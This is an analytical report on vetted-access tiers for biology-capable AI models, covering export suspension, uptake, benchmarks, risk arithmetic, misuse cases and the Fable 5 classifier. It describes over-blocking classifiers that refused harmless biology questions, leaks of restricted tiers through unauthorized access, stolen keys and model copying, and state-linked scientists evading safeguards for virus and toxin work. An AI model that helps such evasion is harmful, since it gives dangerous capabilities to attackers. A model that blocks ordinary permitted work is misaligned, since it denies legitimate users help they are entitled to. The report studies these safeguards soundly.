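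Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The word "approve" is striking because Anthropic had released the model without needing anyone's approval. Lutnick did not explain in his statement what another developer's model would have to do to pass.

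Biologists probably lost little relaxed access in the suspension, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only for defensive cybersecurity and Fable was already sending professional biology questions to an older model. Scientists mostly lost Fable's help with coding, writing and data analysis. If the order had come a few months later, it would also have cut off the first members of the Life Sciences Verification Program.

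A vetted program could prepare for such an order more easily than a public service with hundreds of millions of users. A university could record which of its approved users are US nationals, so that the developer could keep their accounts open. Its other users would still lose access. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, similarly advises developers and customers to consider whether they need nationality controls.

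### Access outside the United States

Anthropic was expanding foreign access to its Mythos models just before the order. On June 2, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company was adding groups in 15 countries, which would bring the total to about 200. Some were in healthcare, but their access was for finding software vulnerabilities. A foreign hospital among them would not have gained permission to use Mythos for virology.

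Foreign governments can also get access to test a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's June statement. This gives British officials evidence about the risks, but it doesn't give British public-health laboratories a model for vaccine research. Even access for testing isn't guaranteed. In September, ITPro carried a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of one of the company's models.

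On its page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic neither repeats Mythos 5.1's limit to US organizations nor confirms that foreign life scientists qualify. OpenAI invites allied governments more clearly through Rosalind Biodefense, but it hasn't published a list of eligible countries, so a health ministry may have to apply to find out whether its country counts as an ally.

### Weighing the government's role

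The best argument for involving governments in vetting is that they can catch people a developer would admit. A state-backed applicant may have a real laboratory, good publications and a cooperative university. An AI company would have trouble learning who secretly funds the work, while an intelligence agency might already know. Government checks are most valuable for the few capabilities that could help a well-resourced team. For a known enzyme researcher who wants help with a routine experiment, a government check would add delay and probably little safety.

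However, a program that depends on one government can fail for reasons unrelated to its users. The suspension lasted 19 days, and if GPT-Rosalind were unavailable for that long during an outbreak, CEPI would lose almost a fifth of its 100-day schedule. Agencies within one government may also disagree about a company. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, a few months before the company enrolled life scientists in partnership with the same government.

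Andrew Bloster, a manager at the software-security firm Black Duck, told ITPro that security leaders were now wary of AI services that could be launched and then withdrawn from the global market. A foreign laboratory can reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready and storing its data and protocols where it can reach them without the first. However, it may not have a second model that will answer blocked virology questions.

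Governments themselves can also misuse the models for weapons work and describe it as defense. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, allows research on dangerous agents for protective purposes, so a military laboratory can claim that work to create a threat is protective research.

No public evidence shows that a US laboratory has misused a model in these deployments. But a developer that relies on the government to identify bad actors has no obvious way to learn if the government itself is misusing a model. OpenAI's power to revoke access is of little use if the company can't see what happens on a closed network.

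The developer could make independent review a condition of access to the most hazardous capabilities. The reviewer would need a clearance, authority to read the laboratory's conversations with the model, and an employer other than the laboratory or the agency that funds it. The reviewer could keep the research secret but tell the developer whether it stayed within the approved mission. If a government refused the review, the developer should leave those capabilities switched off, as it would for a company that refused.

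## Uptake and what vetted researchers gain

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their vetting in some detail, but neither has disclosed in its announcements or application pages how many life scientists it has admitted or refused. Outsiders must rely on a few customer names and the companies' own tests.

### Names instead of numbers

OpenAI has named more participants than Anthropic. It named four GPT-Rosalind customers at launch, including Moderna, and five more organizations have since started or planned to use the model for biodefense. The total is at least nine, because OpenAI also mentioned unnamed "others" at launch. We can't infer much about the number of scientists from this total, since Moderna might have approved five people or 500. OpenAI names no participants on its application form for the tier covering ordinary models.

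Anthropic announced its first life-science participants on August 27, 2026, but didn't name them or say how many there were. The closest it came to giving a number was describing Mythos 5.1's users as "a small set of vetted organizations", which also includes cybersecurity teams.

The larger numbers in Anthropic's announcements don't measure uptake of trusted access. The 10,000 free or discounted seats and most research credits, which now go up to $50,000 per project, leave the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic's rare-disease grants are a partial exception, because the company tells applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers may be eligible for exemptions. A grantee with an exemption effectively has trusted access, but the total number of grants would still be a poor measure of uptake because it would include grantees who only get cheaper access.

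Neither company publishes waiting times for biology applicants. Anthropic promises on its sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, to contact organizations that may be eligible. A laboratory that hears nothing can't tell whether it is ineligible or still in the queue.

Release dates give a minimum wait for the earliest applicants. Anthropic blocked professional biology in Fable 5 at its June 9 launch. On August 18, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the company was still planning to launch an access program for scientists. A virologist who wanted Mythos on the first day therefore probably waited at least ten weeks, whatever her credentials. A drug company outside the United States had to wait 148 days after GPT-Rosalind's launch before it could qualify for the commercial program. These delays reflect the companies' schedules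 and don't show how long a reviewer takes to decide on an application.

### Comparing the public and vetted versions

The gain from access is how much more a researcher can do with the version for vetted users than with the public one. Few published tests measure this directly.

| Test | Restricted model | Comparison model | Is the comparison what the public gets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | Mythos 5.2: 75.3% | Fable 5.2: 74.6% | Yes |
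| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Yes |
| Binder design in 24 hours | Mythos 5.2: 85.1% | Opus 5.5 without safeguards: 82.6% | No |
| Binders confirmed in a laboratory | Mythos Preview: 26.7% | Opus 4.8: 22.6% | Unclear; the public could use the model, but Anthropic doesn't specify which safeguards were on |

According to Vellum, a software vendor, Terminal-Bench-Science tests whether a model can plan a scientific investigation and carry it out in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. The gap between Fable and Mythos is 0.7 points, but Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model's September version, so the true gap could be zero or several points.

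The gap is also small because another model can still solve some of the tasks that Fable's safeguards block. In the September tests, Opus 5 took over the blocked biology tasks. If the model that takes over from Fable 5.2 performs like Opus 5.5, which scored 58.7 percent on the whole test, a block lowers the chance of solving that task by about 17 percentage points. An overall gap of 0.7 points would then mean that the safeguards intervened in only about 4 percent of tasks. A virologist whose tasks all trigger the safeguards would lose the full 17 points, and possibly more if her work is harder for Opus than the average task.

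Average scores on coding tests can stay high even when a weaker model takes over in many trials. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's summary of Anthropic's June system card, reports that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials on a coding benchmark triggered a safety refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 still scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on almost all the coding tests.

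Public users have gained far more from new versions than they would have from vetting. The public version's score on Terminal-Bench-Science rose from 52.6 percent with Fable 5.1 to 74.6 percent with Fable 5.2. A scientist whose work rarely triggers the safeguards has little reason to apply for vetted access.

The binder test measures something narrower. The model has 24 hours to design binders from scratch. Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Because Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, the 2.5-point difference reflects the models' abilities, not the effect of vetting. It suggests that a protein designer would gain more from the relaxed safeguards than from the stronger model. Since the Life Sciences Verification Program also covers Opus, she might get most of the benefit from that less capable model. Readers could estimate the benefit of vetting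 only if Anthropic published the score that an ordinary user gets with the safeguards on.

### Proteins tested in the laboratory

Anthropic's August results are more informative because outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an early restricted model, designed small proteins to bind 15 targets. Of the 1,320 designs tested, 354 bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic chose the targets and wrote the instructions, but it released its prompts and data so that others could check the work.

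The models chose where on each target the proteins should attach, used publicly available tools to design them and decided which candidates to send to the laboratory. A specialist can do the same with those tools, usually over days or weeks. Apart from setting up the task, Anthropic's staff mostly approved requests for network access and kept the computers running.

In the experiment's comparison of the two models, each worked on all its targets in one 48-hour session. Of Mythos Preview's designs, 26.7 percent bound their targets, compared with 22.6 percent of Opus 4.8's. The set-up implies 390 designs per model, 30 for each of 13 targets, so Mythos produced about 104 binders and Opus about 88. If every design were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that Mythos, the restricted model, was better.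 Opus also found binders for TNFα, an inflammation protein that several expert groups had struggled with, while Mythos found none.

The way Anthropic ran the model seems to have mattered at least as much. When Mythos Preview worked on each target in separate 24-hour sessions, with more computing power per target, its hit rate rose to 35.1 percent, though this run included two additional targets. The cost of computing also limits what researchers can do with access. Each 48-hour session could use up to 12,500 hours on H100s, a type of high-end graphics processor. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is up to $25,000, so a small laboratory might get into the program and still be unable to afford to repeat the experiment.

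Anthropic compares these hit rates with the 10 to 15 percent typical of protein design, a range it calculated from a public database of earlier designs. The comparison supports the claim that Claude is good at this work, but the earlier designers had different targets and budgets. A group of specialists with the same targets, time and computing power would have been a better control. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, Mythos Preview had a 40 percent hit rate, against 3.7 percent among entrants in an Adaptyv competition with the same target. For maltose-binding protein, Mythos Preview and Opus produced no confirmed binders among 90 designs.

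Mythos 5.1 later did better. Nearly half of its designs for 12 targets bound successfully in tests by two outside organizations. On three targets, it achieved binding ten times as strong as that of the best competition designs. But for the Nipah virus protein, that comparison leaves out a rival design that attaches to a different part of the protein and binds about as strongly as Claude's best. Anthropic reported no results for Fable 5.1 or an Opus model in the same experiment, so the experiment doesn't show what a vetted scientist gained over a public user.

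Users can also get real laboratory help without vetting. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one chemical sample, and in 19 minutes the model calculated a purity of 96.4 percent, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33 percent. One routine sample proves little about general accuracy, but a chemist with many such files may not need Mythos.

### GPT-Rosalind's RNA results

OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. The two tasks were to predict how RNA sequences would function and to generate new ones. The sequences were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers from public papers. OpenAI compared the model's results with 57 past scores by human experts.

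The model's best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of experts in prediction and around the 84th in generation. If each submission were only as good as a randomly chosen expert's, the best of ten would still beat the 95th percentile about 40 percent of the time and the 84th more than 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's results are therefore compatible with a model whose typical submission is about as good as a typical expert's. The advantage of taking the best of ten would be smaller if the model's submissions were similar to each other, or if the experts had also submitted several times and kept their best scores.

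Even expert-level performance would be useful, because a company could run the model far more often than it could hire an expert. But the test doesn't measure the gain from vetting, since OpenAI reported no score for a general model. LABBench2 is a better guide because it compares GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.4. The most notable improvement was in planning molecular cloning, which involves choosing the DNA pieces and enzymes to assemble a new sequence. A laboratory that clones genes every week might therefore benefit a lot, while one that mainly searches the literature might notice little difference. OpenAI has since released stronger general models, so an organization applying now should compare GPT-Rosalind with them on its own work.

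### Researchers' experience and output

The complaints on OpenAI's forum about qualifying for access don't show how long most decisions take or how many disappointed users leave. Testimonials from satisfied customers in a company's launch material don't show this either, because the company chooses whom to feature.

It is also uncertain how much a better model changes the research a laboratory completes. OpenAI argues that improvements in early drug discovery compound later, through better targets and stronger hypotheses. Anthropic is more cautious in its protein-design post and attributes much of the delay in drug development to policy and operations. If a new drug takes 12 years and a model saves two months of protein design, the direct saving is about 1.4 percent of the total time. The benefit could be much larger if the model helps a company avoid a target that would have failed in year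 eight, but confirming this would take years.

Neither company cites an independent study of research output in its launch announcement. A developer with limited places could make such a study possible by admitting equally qualified laboratories in random order. With 40 laboratories, for example, it could admit 20 now and 20 in six months, while outside researchers record how many experiments each group completes, how many succeed and how much staff time they take. Comparing early customers with everyone else would be less reliable, because companies such as Moderna had more money and staff to begin with.

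### What a program should publish

An outsider could judge uptake much better if developers published a few figures every quarter.

| Figure | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| Applications, admissions, refusals, withdrawals and undecided cases | Whether 300 admissions came from 400 applicants or 20,000 |
| Refusals by broad reason | Whether applicants mostly lack documents or raise safety concerns |
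| Median wait and the wait that 90 percent of applicants stay under | Whether a laboratory can plan an experiment around the decision |
| Admissions by country and type of institution | Whether small, poor or foreign laboratories get in |
| People who used their access in the past month | Whether approval leads to actual use |
| Renewals, departures and suspensions | Whether users find the access worth keeping and how often it ends for cause |
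| Requests that the public safeguards would have blocked, and requests still blocked | How much the relaxed safeguards help |

Waiting times should include undecided applications. Suppose 100 laboratories apply on the same day, 40 get an answer within two weeks, and the other 60 are still waiting three months later. The median wait among decided cases is at most two weeks, but the typical applicant has waited at least three months.

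Publishing totals would give attackers little help, but developers should combine very small categories. Otherwise, readers could identify, for example, the only military laboratory in a small country that was refused access.

To fill in the last row of the table, Anthropic could run Fable's classifiers on vetted users' requests without acting on the results, then report how often they would have intervened. If the rate were 60 percent for virologists and 2 percent for enzyme engineers, the virologists would be getting far more from the program than an average benchmark score suggests. Anthropic could also find approved laboratories whose work almost never triggers the public safeguards and ask whether they still need the exemption.

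## Testing whether the tiers still protect

The relaxed safeguards that let a virologist finish her experiment would also help an attacker who got into the same tier. The tier still protects the public if few attackers get in and the developer stops most of those who do.

### Where a tier can leak

An attacker can benefit from a restricted model without passing the vetting. The table lists the main ways this can happen and the most effective safeguards against each.

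| Leak | Main safeguards | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The developer admits someone it should have refused | Checks on the person, the institution and the project | Attackers with real jobs and plausible projects |
| A legitimate user starts to misuse the access | Monitoring, and colleagues who review each other's use | Work that resembles the approved project |
| An outsider steals or borrows an account | Secure sign-in, keys that expire, alerts for unusual use | Whatever the outsider asks before anyone notices |
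| A user passes answers to someone else | Limits on what the tier unlocks, and screening of DNA orders | Most written advice |
| Someone trains another model on the answers | Usage limits and detection of bulk copying | A copy without the original's safeguards |

A restricted tier has already leaked in cybersecurity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced its limited release. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic had admitted only about 40 companies, but a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A biology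 tier that admits organizations has the same weakness, because approving 40 organizations can give thousands of people access.

Stolen access can also last long enough to be useful to the thief. Anthropic's September misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes criminals who used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Someone who stole a vaccine laboratory's key could get many rounds of troubleshooting help in that time.

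Tiers are less able to prevent copying because the copier may not need the restricted version. Anthropic reports that since February it has disrupted attempts by seven laboratories in China to train their own models on Claude's answers. It has seen no attempts to do this with Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which is some evidence that restricting access helps. But the company found that a model trained this way can help people gain dangerous biological capabilities even if the copied answers contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over. A copier could probably get some of Mythos's ability from Fable, the public version of the same model.

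Once a vetted user has passed an answer to a friend, only safeguards outside the program can help. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends mandatory screening of DNA orders, which works whichever model or person produced the design. But Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes a study in which AI tools generated thousands of variant sequences for dangerous agents that some screening systems missed. The researchers also proposed improvements.

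### A simple model of the risk

The risk a tier adds in a year is the product of four numbers: how many people have access, the share of them who intend harm, how much the model raises each attacker's chance of causing an epidemic, and the chance that nobody stops the attacker in time.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model with no access restrictions has 100 million users, 100 of whom are attackers. Ninety of the attackers have no laboratory training, and the model adds 1 in 100,000 to each one's chance of success. The other ten have training and equipment, and the model adds 1 in 1,000 to each one's chance. Only trained attackers can get into the tiers.

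| | No restrictions | Broad tier | Narrow tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 100 million | 50,000 | 500 |
| Share with harmful intent | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Attackers with access, on average | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average uplift per attacker | About 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of stopping an attacker in time | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Added chance of an epidemic per year | About 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.0002% |

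On these numbers, the broad tier adds about one seventeenth as much risk as removing the restrictions for everyone would. The narrow tier adds far less than the broad tier, mostly because it has a hundredth as many people.

If better monitoring raised the broad tier's chance of stopping an attacker from 50 to 90 percent, the risk would fall to a fifth of its previous level. The share of users with harmful intent could change the result much more, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. If it is 1 in 5,000, all ten trained attackers are in the broad tier and the added risk is 0.5 percent, more than half of what it would be with no restrictions. Keeping out the 90 untrained attackers would do little in this case because they account for only about 8 percent of the unrestricted risk.

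The broad tier's risk depends just as much on how much the model helps trained attackers. If it helps them no more than it helps novices, the risk falls a hundredfold, to 1 in 200,000 per year. If it raises their chance of success by 1 percentage point, the risk rises tenfold.

Stolen accounts would add to these figures. If outsiders broke into one in 1,000 of the broad tier's accounts each year, 50 unvetted people would have access, and one trained attacker among them would double the risk.

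The result therefore depends mainly on how many trained attackers get in and how much the model helps them. A developer can't learn the number of attackers from its admission records, as the earlier example of 10,000 applicants showed, but it can run experiments to measure how much the model helps.

### Do experts gain little?

One defense of trusted access is that experts already know how to do dangerous work, so a model adds little to what a malicious expert could do alone. If so, the trained attackers in the example would gain almost nothing and even a broad tier would be fairly safe, but an honest vaccine researcher would also gain little, and the program would hardly be worth running. A model might also save an expert months of work without teaching her anything she couldn't have learned elsewhere, and an attacker would value that time too.

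The largest laboratory trial so far tested novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off. The participants worked without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus common in gene therapy.

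Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.759). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent of the others), and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

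So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore can't rule out useful help to novices, though it makes a very large effect on ordinary laboratory tasks unlikely for models of that generation. Participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, as a real attacker would.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from the models than novices do, because experts can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. Their trial didn't include any experts to test this. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices mostly lacked hands-on skills that are easier to learn by watching. Experts already have those skills. The models also often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task,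 errors that an experienced molecular biologist might have noticed.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. Of their 57 novices, ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered biology questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and each typically did one long task with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

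Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions, the novices scored 27.7 percent and the experts 22.2 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and nobody tested them with a model.

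One task in that study weakly supports the view that experts gain less. In a long virology design exercise, every participant received the most important paper at the start. The group with models scored 53.4 percent, and the group without them scored 58.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues think that handing out the paper removed much of the models' potential contribution, which was finding the right source. A virologist who already knows her field's papers might therefore gain little from a model on such a task. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the exercise's instructions.

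The study also raises a problem for the public default. Of the participants with models, 89.6 percent gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Not all of them necessarily got dangerous help, and developers have since strengthened their classifiers. But keeping an attacker out of the vetted tier accomplishes nothing if the public version answers the attacker's questions.

All the models in both studies are from 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks" and could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. If that is right, the model should be able to help experts with those tasks. But Anthropic didn't name the tasks in the announcement, and the claim rests on its own assessments. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial had also done better than experts on some biology tests,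 yet they helped novices only modestly in the laboratory.

The claim that experts gain little is therefore unproven. It is probably wrong for design and data analysis with current models, but it may be right for hands-on work that an expert has done many times. Until someone tests experts directly, a developer deciding how large a tier to allow should assume that a trained attacker gains more than a novice.

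### Five cases of possible misuse

Anthropic's September report describes five groups of users. Four were working with viruses or toxins in state-linked programs or institutes, and one was working in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional setting.

| Research | Setting | What Claude did | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Military research institute | Later edited research documents | Blocked the grant application |
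| Adapting a highly lethal bird flu to mammals | Credible institution outside the US | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defenses | State-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
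| Cataloging venom molecules and designing new ones | State-supported program | Helped build the catalog and a design tool, with painkillers as the stated goal | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins | National research program | Helped with the designs and with progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic banned the accounts it found and withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It describes the people involved as "working scientists" and doesn't assert that they intended harm. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying of the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

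Some news coverage overstated the evidence. Engadget headlined Campbell's article with the claim that scientists had used Claude to further biological weapon research. In a 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of which it describes as ordinary civilian science. CNN, in an article carried by KEYT, described the 35 efforts as having potentially concerning activity.

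None of the five cases came from a vetted biology tier. The users had hidden their locations, in most cases because Anthropic doesn't offer service there, and they used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The cases are therefore better evidence of who wants such help than of whether vetting works.

These cases are still a warning against relying on credentials. Most of these users would probably have passed a check of their degrees, publications and employment. Checking their country and institution would probably have stopped them, but only because they were in places Anthropic doesn't serve. The same chikungunya project at a university in an eligible country might have passed both checks. The warning signs were in the projects. The chikungunya project involved a military site, and the researcher in the toxin case wanted to keep the agents vague.

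An honest applicant can also be wrong about the purpose of her own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons program that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A reviewer who interviewed one of them might have found the researcher sincere and the explanation good.

Anthropic built its classifier to keep known, potentially catastrophic weapons out of novices' reach, so the venom and toxin researchers met few obstacles. The company thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users, with stored records that let it notice misuse. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, also wants only trusted researchers to have access. He told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored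 biological weapons developers" using AI models. He assumed that the researchers intended to develop weapons, which Anthropic declined to assert.

A skeptic could say these were scientists doing ordinary research in countries where they couldn't buy the product. They had to hide their location whatever they were studying, so the secrecy is weak evidence of a weapons program. Three of the five projects had stated aims that were medical or involved weakening a virus. In the bird flu case, Anthropic itself estimates that the help was mostly clerical. Anthropic also chose the cases, withheld the details an outsider would need to check them, and runs the kind of program it recommends.

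Ynetnews reports more general skepticism from scientists such as Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai. They caution that chatbots alone don't make biological weapons easy to produce, because making a working virus takes specialized knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work. That is a good argument about novices, but it is less reassuring here because the virus researchers were trained and apparently had laboratories.

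The cases show that qualified scientists seek help with some of the work that vetted tiers unlock, and that a few of them hide facts a reviewer would want to know. The skeptics are right that the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. They do make the ten trained attackers in the risk example more plausible, but the real number could still be zero or a hundred.

### Insider risk

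Vetting is weakest against someone who has earned trust over many years. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, may be an example. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent them. He died in 2008 before any trial, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't definitively establish where the spores came from.

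If the FBI was right, the attacker had the expertise, the employer and the legitimate project that AI developers look for, and would probably have passed their checks. He did it without an AI model, so the case illustrates harmful intent in a trusted person but provides no evidence about uplift from AI. One disputed case also can't show how common such people are.

One reason to keep checking scientists after admission is that someone who was trustworthy when her university hired her can be dangerous ten years later. Her colleagues are more likely than the developer to notice the change. For the most hazardous capabilities, the developer could require a second approved scientist to review each session, so that an insider would have to deceive or recruit someone who understands the work. A lone insider who uses the model only for requests that fit the approved project could still escape notice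 by both her colleagues and the reviewer.

### What would show that a tier protects

A year without a known incident is weak evidence that misuse is rare. If a tier has 500 users and nobody misuses it for a year, the rate of misuse could still be as high as about 1 in 170 users per year, at the 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, as in the risk example, a developer would need about 150,000 users and a year with no misuse, assuming its monitoring detects every case.

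A high refusal rate on the public version isn't good evidence either. Turner's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes RefusalBench, a test by a company that sells AI tools for biology, in which refusal rates for 19 models given the same prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent of the harmless prompts, up from 33 percent for its predecessor, but refused no more of the dual-use ones.

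Direct tests would be more convincing. An outside group could submit realistic fake applications and count how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers caught 40 out of 50, their true detection rate would probably be between about 67 and 89 percent, which is precise enough to use in the risk calculation.

Testers could also check the monitoring by working with a few approved laboratories to send, at unannounced times, harmless requests that look like off-project work. They would record how many the developer noticed and how long it took. A developer that notices 90 percent within a day offers much better protection than one that takes a month to notice the same share.

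The third test would be a trial that randomly assigns trained scientists to the public version, the vetted version or no model, and gives all of them harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. This would measure both the uplift a malicious expert might get and the benefit to honest ones. Turner points out that a large trial can cost millions and go out of date when the next model appears. He describes a proposal by Jasper Götting of SecureBio to record where participants fail or succeed with a model's help and match those moments to benchmark tasks. Developers could then rerun the cheap benchmark on each new model and repeat the full trial only occasionally.

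No developer or outside evaluator appears to have published any of these tests for a biology tier. Hong and colleagues studied novices, as did Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI's published accuracy figures for its monitor cover the boundary set for the public. Anthropic's September report describes misuse that the company caught but does not estimate how much it missed. SecureBio's examination of Anthropic's risk report may improve estimates of what the models can do, but it does not address whether a reviewer would spot a false applicant.

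Submitting fake applications would be the cheapest test to run. A developer could pay an outside group to submit 50 of them among the real ones over a few months, then publish the share its reviewers caught without revealing how they identified the fakes.

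## Setting the default for everyone else

A tier also affects people who never apply for it. Once a developer can send vetted biologists to a less restricted version of its model, it may decide that it can afford to block more of what the public asks. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Legitimate users who need the blocked help can move to the tier.
- Users who can't move lose little.
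- The stricter default stops misuse that a looser one would let through.
- The developer will keep making its classifiers more precise, even after the tier has satisfied its most influential critics.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 is a good test of them, because Anthropic made its biology default much stricter and then partly reversed the change within two months.

### The Fable 5 launch

Before June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic extended them to most of biology and chemistry and sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The company had become concerned about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they beat specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect shell assembly in a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic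 hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic chose such broad classifiers because it wanted to release the model quickly. Less than three months earlier, it had believed that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic later estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

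Biologists could not apply for better access on launch day. Anthropic promised only that some biomedical researchers could join an access program "in the coming weeks".

Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of all sessions, but that average includes sessions that never mention biology. A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard exam benchmark. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

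The test had so few questions per subject that the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance, and it covered only one version of the classifier. Fable also answered some simple questions, including "what is cancer" and "what is DNA", according to AIChief. But at least some of the blocking did nothing for safety, since attackers don't need help with questions about giraffes.

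### The safety margin and the August revision

Anthropic sorts requests into harmless, dual-use and harmful, and its public classifier is meant to block the last two. The company deliberately sets the blocking boundary slightly inside the harmless category, so the classifier also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless.

Because of the margin, the classifier may still block a dangerous request that it judges to be somewhat safer than it is. The margin also limits jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the boundary exposes only harmless material. Anthropic made this case for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers and said their margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Its biology classifiers use the same design.

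A margin improves safety only if the classifier can distinguish harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones from those that don't. The giraffe question should have been far from the boundary. If the classifier flagged biological vocabulary in general, widening the margin mostly blocked more homework questions.

To fix this, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, called its constitution. Over several weeks, its staff wrote detailed exceptions for harmless uses and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then used the revised rules to generate new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research.

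The new classifier went live on August 6 and cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic later said this figure was for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Professional research requests still went to an Opus model, which by then was Opus 5. Fable 5.1 launched in September with the same biology safeguards, according to Anthropic.

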